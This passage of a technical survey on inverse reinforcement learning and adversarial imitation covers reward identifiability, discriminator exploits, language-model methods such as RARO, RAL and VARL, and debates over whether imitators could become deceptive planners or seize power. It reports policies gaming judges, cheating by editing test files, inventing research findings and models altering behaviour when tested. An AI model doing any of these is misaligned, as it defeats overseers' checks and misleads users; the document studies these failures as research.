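With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, a movement that no demonstration contained. This was good early evidence that a recovered reward can carry over where a policy can't. However, the ant reached only 41% of the score it achieved with the true reward, and GAIL's policy was not trained with the new body. Restricting the reward to states can also lower the score. On the ordinary HalfCheetah task, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with one that used actions.

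### What further evidence can settle

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. They assume that the demonstrator follows the causal entropy model and gives every action some probability. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v(s′) over the possible next states)

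produces the policy π, and v is its value function. Setting v to zero gives the log-probability reward that only restates the policy. In a town with 100 junctions and three exits at each, the reward consists of 300 numbers. The policy fixes only 200, because the three probabilities at each junction must add up to 1. The other 100 are free, one for each junction.

Observing people with the same reward in a second environment can remove this freedom. Each environment gives one equation of the form above for every state and action. Subtracting one set from the other eliminates the reward and leaves 300 equations for the 200 unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough. A difference in how much people discount the future can have the same effect. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized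 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping: the method fails if different potentials in the two environments can make the shaped rewards identical.

The closed road is a useful second environment for the courier. If he knows about the closure and wants to serve a side completely, he turns right at the first junction, but if he only likes the left-hand road at that junction, he still takes it. The theorem assumes that the reward for each state and action is the same in both environments, so the state has to include which side he has served. If the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the recovered reward.

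One environment can be enough if people have a deadline. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kim and others for deterministic worlds, where the reward function is the same at every step and each trajectory has a fixed length. A person with many steps left may go out of his way to reach a valuable place, but near the end he has too little time. Comparing his early and late choices in the same state therefore separates immediate rewards from future ones. This works, for example, if he can stay in his starting state for a step and the horizon is at least one step longer than the journey to the farthest state. The courier doesn't meet such a condition, because he always reaches a given junction with the same number of steps left.

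Asking people to compare trajectories also helps. The table follows Skalse and colleagues, who assume unlimited data from one environment and Boltzmann-rational people:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Shaping, how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, and anything no trip can reach |
| Comparisons of whole trips | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and anything no trip can reach |
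| Comparisons of any parts of trips | Only transitions that can't happen |

People's inconsistency helps, because how often they choose the better option shows how much better it is. But while the road is open, even comparisons of parts of trips can't determine the barrier's reward, since nobody can turn left and meet a barrier. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining data sources helps when they leave different things undetermined. In a fixed environment, most sources leave similar things undetermined, so data from several environments may be more useful than more data from one.

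Most of this ambiguity about the reward is harmless if the aim is only to find the best policy in the original environment. All these results also depend on having the right model of how people make mistakes.

### Training a new policy on the recovered reward

The theory assumes that the learner has found a reward that explains the behaviour. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues tested this in *EvIL* (2024) by training a new policy from scratch on the final reward in the unchanged environment. On Ant, the new policy ended with a negative score. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, it stopped improving before it reached the demonstrator's level. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) reports a similar weakness. An agent that used GAIL's reward but not its policy did worst of the methods in an ordinary imitation test.

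A reward recovered by an adversarial method may be poor at training a new policy from scratch, which Sapora and colleagues attribute to how these methods save computation. Older methods, such as that of Ziebart and colleagues, solve the planning problem again after every change to the reward, so their final reward has already produced a good policy from scratch. GAIL and AIRL only adjust the existing policy a little after each change. Their final discriminator has therefore been guiding a nearly competent policy, and an untrained one visits quite different states.

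Their remedies expose the discriminator to more kinds of learner:

1. Keep the rollouts of all earlier policies, so that the discriminator doesn't forget old mistakes.
2. Train several discriminators, each with its own policy, and average their rewards.
3. Occasionally replace the policy with a random one during training.

Policies trained from scratch then did much better, although learning was still slow on Walker and Ant. To speed up learning, the researchers searched for a helpful potential Φ. In theory the best choice is the value function of the optimal policy, because the shaped reward then shows immediately which action is best. But a value function learned along with the demonstrator's policy slowed training on three of the four tasks, probably because it was accurate only in states that a good policy visits. The researchers instead tried random variations of Φ and moved towards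 those that made new policies learn fastest. With 64 variations in each of 300 rounds, this took 19,200 training runs, so the method is practical only in a simulator that needs little compute.

Two further tests measured whether the reward carried over to new conditions. One replaced 5% of the learner's actions with random ones, and the other changed the lengths of the body's limbs and the range of its joints. Policies retrained on the shaped reward did better than clones in both, and the clones' performance fell most when the body changed. As with the disabled ant, the comparison favours the reward, because the retrained policies could practise in the new conditions and the clones could not. The results support recovering a reward when such practice is possible, but they give little evidence about a machine that has to cope with a change at once.

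### When other people respond

Other people are part of a learner's environment, so a change in their habits can affect the learner in the same way as a closed road. People can also find and exploit the learner's weaknesses.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, study demonstrators in a *Nash equilibrium*, where none of them could gain by changing only their own behaviour. They ask whether the policies that imitate these demonstrators are also in equilibrium. They measure this with the *Nash gap*, the most that any one player could gain by deviating while the others keep to their learned policies.

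The courier's route might include a narrow bridge that only one van can cross at a time. Other drivers always let him go first because they know he would refuse to back up. Since nobody challenges him, the recordings never show him refusing. An imitator can match every recorded state and action and still back up when another driver pushes forward. A driver who discovers this can go first at every crossing, so the total advantage grows in proportion to the number of crossings.

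Bergerault and colleagues prove that even if the learner matches the demonstrators' occupancy measure exactly, the Nash gap can grow in proportion to the horizon when the demonstrators never visit some states. If they visit every state, matching both states and actions exactly leaves no gap, because it determines the policy in every state. Matching only how often they visit each state still isn't enough. In a cooperative game with three states, the demonstrators and the imitators both spend a third of their time in each state, but the demonstrators earn an average of 2/3 of a point per step and the imitators lose a point per step.

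Matching does guarantee something when nobody deviates. Let n be the number of players, H the effective horizon, and ε the largest average difference between a player's learned and demonstrated action probabilities, in the states the demonstrators visit. If everyone follows the learned policies, no player's return falls short of the demonstrators' by more than

n × ε × H²

If each demonstrator's behaviour is the best choice whatever the others do, the Nash gap has a similar upper limit that is twice as large. With two players, an effective horizon of 100 and an ε of 0.0001, the gap is at most 4 points out of a possible 200. The bridge example doesn't meet this condition, because refusing to back up benefits a driver only if the other driver gives way.

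Between these extremes, the limit depends on how sharply a player's best response changes when the others change slightly. Rewarding players for some randomness can make the change more gradual. But an engineer generally can't tell how exploitable the policies are just from knowing that the copying error is small. Even with complete knowledge of the game, finding the smallest Nash gap consistent with a given matching error is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient general method for doing that.

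These results concern imitators that learn from recordings alone. Rollouts could reveal the weakness at the bridge only if the other drivers in the simulator sometimes push forward. In the roundabout tests of SHAIL, the other cars mostly repeated their recorded movements, so they couldn't exploit an imitator. A machine could use a recovered reward to help work out its own response to a challenge, but it would also need an estimate of what the other driver wants, which recordings leave ambiguous too. Bergerault and colleagues suggest adding examples of poorer play to the demonstrations. At the bridge, this would mean recording what the courier does when somebody refuses to let him go first.

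## Training a policy to fool a classifier: gains and new failures

In adversarial imitation, the policy can exploit weaknesses in its own discriminator. Its reward rises with the discriminator's score, whether because its behaviour has become more like the demonstrator's or because it exploits an error in the score. Behavioural cloning has no learned score to exploit, so it avoids these failures, but it also lacks the rollouts and corrections that adversarial imitation provides.

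### Rewards that lengthen or shorten an episode

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and the common alternative, log D, is never positive. In most implementations the policy earns nothing after an episode ends, so the sign of the reward affects how long it tries to keep going. Suppose the discriminator outputs ½ at every step because it can't tell the learner from the demonstrator:

−log(1 − ½) = +0.69 a step, so 10 steps earn 6.9 and 100 steps earn 69

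log(½) = −0.69 a step, so 10 steps earn −6.9 and 100 steps earn −69

The positive reward favours the longer episode and the negative one favours the shorter, although neither episode looks more like the demonstrator's.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect in a world with three places. The demonstrator goes from A to B and then to the goal. A learner goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. Against this learner, the best discriminator gives the move from A to B a reward of 0.69, because that move makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and half of the learner's. The move to the goal gets 1.10, because it makes up half of the demonstrator's steps but only a quarter of the learner's. The move back to A gets zero, because the demonstrator never makes it. Without discounting, the direct route earns 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79, and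 the detour earns 0.69 + 0 + 0.69 + 1.10 = 2.48. Zero is the lowest reward this formula can give, so the learner loses no reward by going back and can then collect the first reward again.

A reward of log D is always negative, so the learner can sometimes get a higher total by ending the episode early than by imitating. Suppose a simulated figure should walk for 100 steps, and a fall ends the episode. Walking so well that the discriminator outputs ½ at every step gives a total reward of −69. Falling over at once gives −4.6, even if the discriminator assigns only a 1% probability that the behaviour is the demonstrator's. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that it is mostly negative early in training, when the learner is easy to tell apart from the demonstrator, so their agents often learned to end the episode instead of imitating.

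A reward bias that suits the task can make an imitation method look better than it is. On Hopper, where the figure has to stay upright, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always output ½. The policy then had no information about the demonstrator, only a constant positive reward for each step it didn't fall. It still reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and did better than a policy trained by behavioural cloning. GAIL's full score on Hopper shows that its discriminator helps, but part of that score comes from the reward being positive.

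Their solution is to extend every demonstration and rollout with a "finished" state, marked by an extra input, so that the discriminator learns a reward for it as it does for any other state. In the example with three places, suppose each record lasts ten steps, including those in the finished state. The learner that takes the detour spends less time in the finished state than the demonstrator does, so that state earns a reward of 0.85 a step. The direct route now earns 7.9 and the detour 6.6.

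Kostrikov and colleagues also tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People gave 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. The usual positive reward failed completely, while the version with a finished state quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

The bias arises only when episodes vary in length. The courier makes two turns on every trip, so a reward of either sign would work for him. The same is true of Orsini and colleagues' robot-hand tasks, where all the learner's episodes had the same length.

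### Classifiers that use irrelevant differences

The discriminator learns to tell the learner's data from the demonstrator's, and it can use any difference between them, including ones irrelevant to the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains why this problem gets worse as the learner improves. At first, the discriminator can recognise the learner by its clumsy movements. Once those movements resemble the demonstrator's, the discriminator has to rely on other differences, such as the lighting or the wear on a robot's gripper.

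If the discriminator relies on a cue the learner can't change, the reward stops depending on what the learner does. Suppose the courier's recorded trips took place in summer and the learner drives in winter. A discriminator that uses snow to tell them apart might output 0.01 for everything the learner does, so every turn earns the same reward.

Żołna and colleagues observed the problem in simulated robot arms that learned from camera images of 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, lifting a red block, an episode could earn up to 200 points, and an improved GAIL scored about 165. Its score fell to about 30 when the researchers added two irrelevant blocks to the table. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration, so it could identify the learner by any other arrangement. The learner did much better when its training episodes started from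 the recorded arrangements. The discriminator also scored new human demonstrations below ½, classifying them as machine-produced.

Ordinary measures against overfitting can't fully solve this, because the discriminator must use the red block's position to reward lifting the block. Żołna and colleagues instead train it to ignore differences that are present before the task begins. They take the first ten frames of each demonstration and rollout. Whenever the discriminator can tell these frames apart better than chance, training reverses its objective on them, so that it stops relying on those differences. With this change, the score with extra blocks rose to about 180.

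The solution depends on an engineer finding frames that differ only in irrelevant ways. It also needed random changes to the images' colours and framing during training, without which the score with extra blocks was about 10. The extra blocks hardly affected cloning, which doesn't use a classifier to tell the human's recordings from the policy's. However, cloning only partly solved the lifting task and failed at three harder ones that the modified adversarial method learned.

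A cue that the learner can control causes a different problem, because the policy will learn to produce it. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that the policy may then settle in states that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour. It adds that researchers commonly pool demonstrations from several sources, which makes accidental cues more likely.

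### Chasing stars

Relevant differences between the human and the machine can also mislead the learner. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of a video game in which a machine should score as many points as possible without doing anything a person wouldn't. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't learn to do. The discriminator may then learn to classify any player that collects a star as human. Training pushes the machine to go after stars, and it can end up with very few points even if it could have matched the person's score.

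The discriminator is correct here, because collecting a star really is evidence of a human player. But the failure is not inevitable in theory. If the person collects a star in one game out of five, a learner that perfectly copies the person's other games has a reverse KL of only log(1/0.8), or 0.22. Minimising this exactly would lead the learner to give up on the stars and keep the points. But a trained discriminator may use a much cruder rule than the exact density ratio, especially if it is a simple function of a few features. Once the two players' points are similar, stars are the easiest remaining difference to detect, and points no longer affect the reward.

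Christiano's remedy is for the human to adapt as well. The player inspects the discriminator, or experiments with it, to find out what makes it classify play as human. He then tries to score highly while playing like the machine, which in this game only requires him to stop collecting stars. The program retrains the discriminator on his new games, and the process repeats until he plays in a way that the learner can match and that still achieves the goal. Likewise, if the courier sometimes used an alley too narrow for the van, he could record trips that avoid the alley.

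This method is somewhat less faithful to how the person would normally behave and, like DAgger, requires a demonstrator who is still available. It is also harder when people and machines approach a task in very different ways. Christiano suggests that in such cases a person could direct an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to this point", which would produce good play without distinctively human movements.

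### Moving the contest to language models

Adversarial imitation takes much less work with language models, because a rollout is just a generated answer and nobody has to build a simulator. Wulfmeier and colleagues found GAIL hard to stabilise on language models in 2024, but several newer methods have made it work by scoring complete answers instead of single tokens. For the courier, this would mean judging whole trips, which exposes the mixed ones. Scoring complete answers also gives each answer one reward regardless of length, so adding tokens doesn't by itself add rewards.

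The methods differ mainly in what the discriminator compares. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, reduce each answer to eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five numbers describing its mix of topics, and its length. Their method, PARED, fits a simple classifier to these features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all, and uses log D as the reward. The best classifier of this kind does no better than chance exactly when the average of every term is the same for the policy's answers and the demonstrations. PARED is therefore close to Abbeel and Ng's earlier feature matching, with the advantage that an engineer can see how much each feature counts.

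*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one language model as both policy and discriminator, in a method called RARO. The discriminator receives the question and two complete answers, one from an expert and one from the policy. It writes out its reasoning before it picks the expert's answer or declares a tie. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate and often larger model as the discriminator, in a method called reinforced adversarial learning (RAL). This discriminator receives one answer at a time, and the policy's reward is the probability it assigns to that answer being a reference answer.

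In RARO and RAL, the policy can write out its reasoning before it answers, but the discriminator is given only the answer. The policy can therefore learn its own way of reaching answers like the expert's, much as GAIfO's learner could use its own actions as long as they had the right effects.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines a discriminator with a program that checks whether the answer is correct. The method, VARL, is meant for tasks where an answer can pass the check and still be poor.

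Energy-based fine-tuning, which Jelassi and colleagues introduced in 2026, is a related method that doesn't need a discriminator to keep up with the policy. According to Wiliński and colleagues, it runs answers through a frozen language model and rewards the policy for matching the average values of that model's internal activations. It combines this reward with the usual log loss. Damani and colleagues see the fixed features as a limitation, because a discriminator that keeps learning can detect differences that nobody specified in advance.

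### The gain over fine-tuning

The table compares supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning, with methods that train against a discriminator. The last column gives the result of reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, where a program could check them. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Measure | Fine-tuning alone | With the discriminator | Reward for correct answers |
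|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARED, after fine-tuning | Wins against the original model | 79.0 | 85.8 | – |
| RARO | Making 24 from four numbers | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| RARO | Mathematics problems | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| RARO | Wins against an expert's poem | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |
| RAL | Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| RAL | Writing code for an arithmetic puzzle | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
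| RAL | Finding a molecule's formula | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

Much of the advantage of RARO and RAL probably comes from reasoning. The demonstrations contain only final answers, so fine-tuning teaches the model to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any steps, which it almost never does correctly. Cai and colleagues varied how many tokens the policy could write when solving the make-24 puzzle. RARO solved 33.1% of puzzles with 256 tokens and 61.3% with 4,096, while fine-tuning stayed at 40.7%. The exception in the table is molecular formulas, where fine-tuning beat RAL by a wide margin. Bou and colleagues suggest that written reasoning matters less for that task.

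A discriminator may teach a model the right style without teaching it to be correct. In Damani and colleagues' experiments on fixing faulty programs, training with a discriminator alone produced small edits like a person's but did not improve accuracy. Bou and colleagues chose tasks whose answers leave little room for style, so errors were among the few differences a discriminator could detect. They also got better results with a more capable discriminator. On the code puzzle, the policy reached 71.8% with a discriminator of 1.7 billion parameters and 87.8% with one of 32 billion. Their best results took longer training than the runs with a reward for correct answers, so the small leads in the table are not evidence that a learned score is better than checking whether answers are correct.

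PARED offers a different comparison because its policy had already learned from the same demonstrations and then trained only on its own new answers. In their main test, Wiliński and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 using 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children, with a separate discriminator for each audience. Another common method, which trains the model to prefer each demonstrated answer to one of its own, reached 82.0% after fine-tuning. Rewarding the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly lowered the result to 73.8%. The demonstrations seem to have contained useful information about how to combine the features. The order was reversed on a second model, Gemma, where the direct reward reached 75.9% and PARED only 61.8%, though both improved on the 50.1% from fine-tuning.

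Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 rather than people. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was the only judge of which answers were better, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour a particular style or length. The win rate also doesn't measure resemblance to the demonstrations, so an improvement isn't evidence of closer imitation. In the runs that began with fine-tuning, the win rate improved even though the policy's features ended up further from those of the demonstrations.

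### When the classifier stands still

A discriminator's reward goes out of date as the policy changes. Wiliński and colleagues tested this by freezing PARED's discriminator after its first fit and then training the fine-tuned model on its reward. The average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532.

The classifier's coefficients show why. For adults, its logit included

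2.57 × ℓ + 2.75 × ℓ²

where ℓ is the length in tokens divided by 2,048. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises this part of the logit from 0.94 to 3.29. If nothing else changes, the odds that the classifier gives to "demonstrator" become more than ten times as high. The formula has no upper limit, and the classifier had been fitted before the policy began writing such long answers.

By the end of training, the classifier usually scored the policy's answers as more expert-like than the expert's. In random pairs of one demonstration and one policy answer, the demonstration scored higher only 7.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the policy matched the expert perfectly. However, the policy's win rate according to the judge was 58.1%, well below the 79.0% it had reached with fine-tuning alone.

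Refitting the classifier as the policy changed kept answers at about 648 tokens and the comparison close to even, at 54%. This version won 85.8% of comparisons. Removing length from the features worked nearly as well whether or not the classifier was frozen, with win rates of 83.7% and 84.6%. Refitting helps most when the features contain a shortcut the policy can exploit, and an engineer can't remove a shortcut without knowing about it in advance.

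Policies can also exploit a stronger frozen model. Bou and colleagues trained a policy to write abstracts of research papers and rewarded it whenever Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook its abstract for the real one in a pair. They told Haiku that the real abstracts were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With RAL's updated discriminator, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and the variety of topics fell at first but then returned to about its starting level.

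An optimal discriminator penalizes repetition because its output, D, depends on the ratio of real to generated density. Suppose oysters are the subject of 0.1% of real abstracts and 98% of the policy's. The discriminator then gives an oyster abstract a D of about 0.001, so the policy has to write about something else to score higher. A frozen model scores each abstract by itself, so it can accept the same topic every time.

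### Keeping a moving classifier useful

Updating the discriminator brings back the difficulties of training two opponents together. Damani and colleagues first gave their discriminator complete stories, and it relied heavily on length. The length of the policy's stories then swung up and down during training, as a learner's left turns can when it follows an out-of-date reward too far. When they replaced each story with a short description of its plot, style and tone, written by another model, training became more stable and the stories improved. As in PARED, the engineer has to decide what the learner should match.

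A discriminator trained only against the latest policy can also become worse at detecting answers from earlier ones, and the two may cycle through the same behaviours. RARO and the final RAL experiment, on grant proposals, therefore include older answers in the discriminator's training. Without them, the accuracy of RARO's smallest model on the mathematics test fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning (35.7%).

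A policy that imitates well also causes a problem, because RARO's discriminator gives a verdict rather than a probability. If it had to label a single answer from a perfect policy, it could only guess, and the policy would receive a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Cai and colleagues found that this made training unstable. Showing the discriminator two answers helps by giving it something to compare, and allowing a tie gives the policy a steady reward when the answers are equally good. In their best setting for mathematics, the discriminator received a reward of 0.55 for a tie, slightly more than the 0.5 it would average by guessing. Accuracy fell to 38.6% without ties and to 36.9% without the paired comparison.

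Bou and colleagues worry more about a discriminator that gets too good too soon, since every answer then earns almost no reward. Their program skips updates while the discriminator's accuracy is above a threshold, but only for a limited time. In the grant-proposal experiment, the rewards came from a slowly changing average of the discriminator's weights. Even so, the discriminator's accuracy repeatedly fell and recovered as the policy found new ways to fool it, and the quality of the abstracts fluctuated too. Damani and colleagues also say that engineering reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it. Wiliński and colleagues report no instability when refitting their discriminator, perhaps because it is a simple formula on eight features and can't fit every quirk of the text.

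### Plausible answers and correct ones

In RAL's experiment on grant proposals, the policy received only a proposal's title and had to write the abstract. People with or working towards a PhD in a biomedical field then saw the generated abstract next to the real one and tried to pick out the machine's. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, no better than chance. When the abstracts came from three leading commercial models, they were wrong on only 21% to 37% of pairs. Language models were harder to fool, and mistook the real abstract for the machine's in 35% of pairs, compared with 4% after fine-tuning.

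Bou and colleagues noticed that the later abstracts had more coherent arguments, with hypotheses that followed from preliminary findings. But the model was given only a title, so it must have invented the findings. Real abstracts report such findings, and the discriminator couldn't check whether they existed, so training rewarded convincing inventions. Bou and colleagues propose giving both the model and the discriminator real results.

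When a program can check answers, VARL uses it to set the reward to zero if the answer fails and to D if it passes. Damani and colleagues chose D over log D because of the same sign problem that made walking figures fall over. With log D, a correct answer that the discriminator scored at 0.5 would earn −0.69 and a wrong one would earn zero, so the policy would earn more by answering incorrectly. Using D ensures that every correct answer earns more than any incorrect one.

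VARL raised accuracy on faulty programs from 50% to 65% while keeping its edits about as small as a person's. Rewarding correctness alone gave similar accuracy, but the model rewrote the programs from scratch despite instructions not to. In a storytelling task, a language model's preference replaced the correctness reward. When a model was trained on that preference alone, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL's stories stayed much closer to the human mix. Its win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, slightly below the rate from training on the preference alone.

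The discriminator can compensate for a faulty check. In one arithmetic task, the model could pass by editing the file that tested its solution. Damani and colleagues used demonstrations written by another model and deliberately included cheating in 10% of them. Policies trained on the check after fine-tuning cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. VARL cheated about 1% of the time and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%.

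Damani and colleagues suggest that once the policy cheats often, the discriminator can use cheating to identify its answers. If the policy cheats on 90% of its passing answers, a perfect discriminator scores a cheating answer 0.1 and an honest one 0.9. This pressure against cheating should stop at 10%, where the policy cheats as often as the demonstrations do. At 1%, a perfect discriminator would score a cheating answer about 0.9 and an honest one slightly less than 0.5, which would encourage more cheating. The policy nevertheless ended up more honest than its demonstrations, a better result than exact matching would have produced.

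## Is an imitator safer than an optimiser, and does the method matter?

The safety case for imitation is that a machine which does only what a person would do has human limits as well as human skills, and nobody has to write down an objective that it could exploit. In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano calls such a machine a "copycat". It predicts what its user would do if he were operating it by remote control, and does that. This rules out most catastrophes without anyone having to foresee them, because a copycat won't carry out an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would.

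Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to human extinction:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who gained it would accept human extinction.
3. A machine that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.

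The first premise is true, but it describes people with human abilities. A machine with human motives that worked thousands of times faster would have opportunities that no person has had, so no recording could show what a person would do with them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from the AI safety organisation LawZero, warns that human-like drives combined with superhuman capabilities could be dangerous. The second premise partly addresses the risk of extinction, but not the risk of lesser abuses of power.

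The fourth premise also needs care, because the imitators at the roundabout often crashed where the recorded drivers never did. But the conclusion about extinction can still hold even if an imitator is quite inaccurate, because a clumsy mistake is very different from a successful plan to take over the world.

### A reward used as a tool

Christiano counts Abbeel and Ng's feature matching as imitation, even though it uses reinforcement learning. In each round, the program looks for a reward that separates the demonstrator from every policy it has found so far, then trains a new policy on that reward. Christiano treats the reward as a classifier, which need not describe what the demonstrator wants. He concludes that the method can never outperform the demonstrator and will reproduce every quirk that its features can measure. For instance, if a feature counts wrong bells and the learner rings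 fewer of them than the courier, the program can separate the two by rewarding wrong bells, and the next policy will ring more of them.

Many safety researchers dismissed mimicry because it seemed unable to exceed human ability. Christiano answers that the demonstrator can use AI systems too. A person could direct a machine that performs basic movements, combining them into a harder task. A second machine could learn from recordings of the two working together, then help with the next set of demonstrations. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he says that imitation needs this kind of bootstrapping to produce very sophisticated behaviour. He considers it an open question whether this approach can make full use of AI systems' abilities.

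Bootstrapping also weakens the safety case. After several rounds, the demonstrator is a person directing machines that nobody has used before, so what a person would do in that position is no longer familiar. Mistakes in copying from one round can end up in the demonstrations for the next.

Christiano sees a bigger problem, which is that imitation is often harder than achieving the goal by other means. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of an engineer designing a new type of jet engine. To imitate the engineer, a machine might need a detailed psychological model of him, which could be much harder to learn than engineering. The difference in difficulty should be smaller for tasks such as negotiation, where an optimiser also has to model people. But if optimisers can design engines before imitators can, developers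 will be tempted to use optimisers.

### The robot that imitates failure

An inexact imitator may not be safe or useful. In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks them over on the other 5%. A robot can stack them only slowly, in ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The usual measures of mismatch give these scores, where lower is better:

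| Robot's failures | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 5% | infinite | 0.66 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 0.59 |

The robot that always fails scores best on both measures, because failing is the only thing the robot and the person can do in the same way. Forward KL is infinite for all three robots, so it can't be used to rank them. The user would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does.

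Christiano concludes that we can't guarantee an imitator will do only what its user would do, and that we shouldn't even want this guarantee. The problem is general, since he writes in *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* that AI systems can imitate people perfectly in very few domains. He thinks it sensible to fall back on maximising either an inferred reward or a person's rating of how well the machine reproduced the intended behaviour. But both reintroduce a score that the machine can exploit.

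### A planner inside the imitator

David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that imitation could itself produce an optimiser:

1. If a flexible model favours simple explanations, training it to copy human decisions should teach it approximately how people make them. This includes planning.
2. The model won't learn exactly the right process.
3. It might therefore contain a planner whose aims differ from the person's. Such a planner would probably seek things that help with almost any aim, such as resources, and could be dangerous.

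For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead. The model might learn to plan without learning the limit, and so consider consequences that the person would ignore. A trained model that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own is called a *mesa-optimiser*.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the task and the model. A clone can copy the courier's second turn with the rule "repeat the first", which involves no planning. The chess network Allie kept pace with strong players much better once its designers added a separate search, so predicting moves hadn't taught it all the planning it needed. A larger network might learn more. Krueger suggests that engineers could restrict the model to prevent it from learning to plan.

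The second premise is hard to dispute because many combinations of planner and reward fit the same behaviour. But Krueger accepts that the resulting mistakes may be fairly harmless, and he is very unsure how serious the problem is.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Cohen and Hutter reply that if the best way to achieve a goal is to take over the world first, no person has ever behaved optimally. The recordings are therefore evidence against any model that attributes such planning to people. Even if a few recorded actions happened to be optimal, a model that predicted human behaviour in most situations and optimal behaviour in a few special ones would be needlessly complicated.

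A rough calculation shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose the unlimited planner starts out 1,000 times as probable as the human-like model because it is simpler. Whenever the two disagree, the human-like model gives the person's actual choice a probability of 90% and the unlimited planner gives it 10%. Each disagreement divides the planner's odds by nine, so after four of them the human-like model is between six and seven times as probable as the planner.

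Choices on which the models agree don't change the odds between them, however many there are. Records of a courier's turns might contain no choice that an unlimited planner would make differently. The text that language models learn from covers far more of human life and should contain many such choices. Cohen and Hutter's reply is therefore stronger for broad records than for narrow ones, and weakest for opportunities that no person has ever had.

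Krueger has also said that he has neural networks in mind, which may not weigh explanations as an ideal statistician would. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits that people put on their plans, and could be dangerous until it does. Further training should correct this, unless the network can prevent the correction.

Hubinger and colleagues described how this might happen in 2019. A planner inside the network behaves well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its own aims once people put the system to use. This is known as *deceptive alignment*. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, and give two reasons to doubt that imitation would have the same result:

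- Nothing in imitation training requires a planner to care about anything beyond the current prediction. A planner that expects to survive later updates, and to act on the world afterwards, needs extra beliefs that don't improve its predictions.
- To pass as human during training, the network must already contain a part that works out what a person would do. The planner's only useful job is to approve that part's output. A constant "yes" would do this equally well, so training should wear the planner away or put its parameters to better use.

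They admit that the second argument depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive. The first argument seems weaker for models that learn from text about how AI systems are trained and used, although knowing these facts is different from having aims that depend on them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites research in which AI systems detected that they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour. But leading language models are trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so this isn't evidence that imitation alone produces deceptive planners. The dispute about pure imitators is still mainly theoretical.

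### What each method encourages

Behavioural cloning does not directly train a machine to pursue long-run consequences, because its loss measures how well the machine matches each recorded action, regardless of what happens next. Training therefore never favours an action for the influence it would later bring the machine. But a clone of people who plan for the long term may still behave as if it plans that way too, which is why Krueger's argument applies to cloning.

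Adversarial imitation rewards an action for its later effects. This helps a driving policy get back on the road, but the policy can also learn to reach situations where the discriminator is inaccurate. The policy then only has to resemble a person closely enough that the discriminator can't tell them apart.

Taylor and colleagues give the example of a discriminator that can judge grammar but not content. It would train a policy to write grammatical answers, whether or not they were correct. RAL's invented research findings are a real example of the same weakness.

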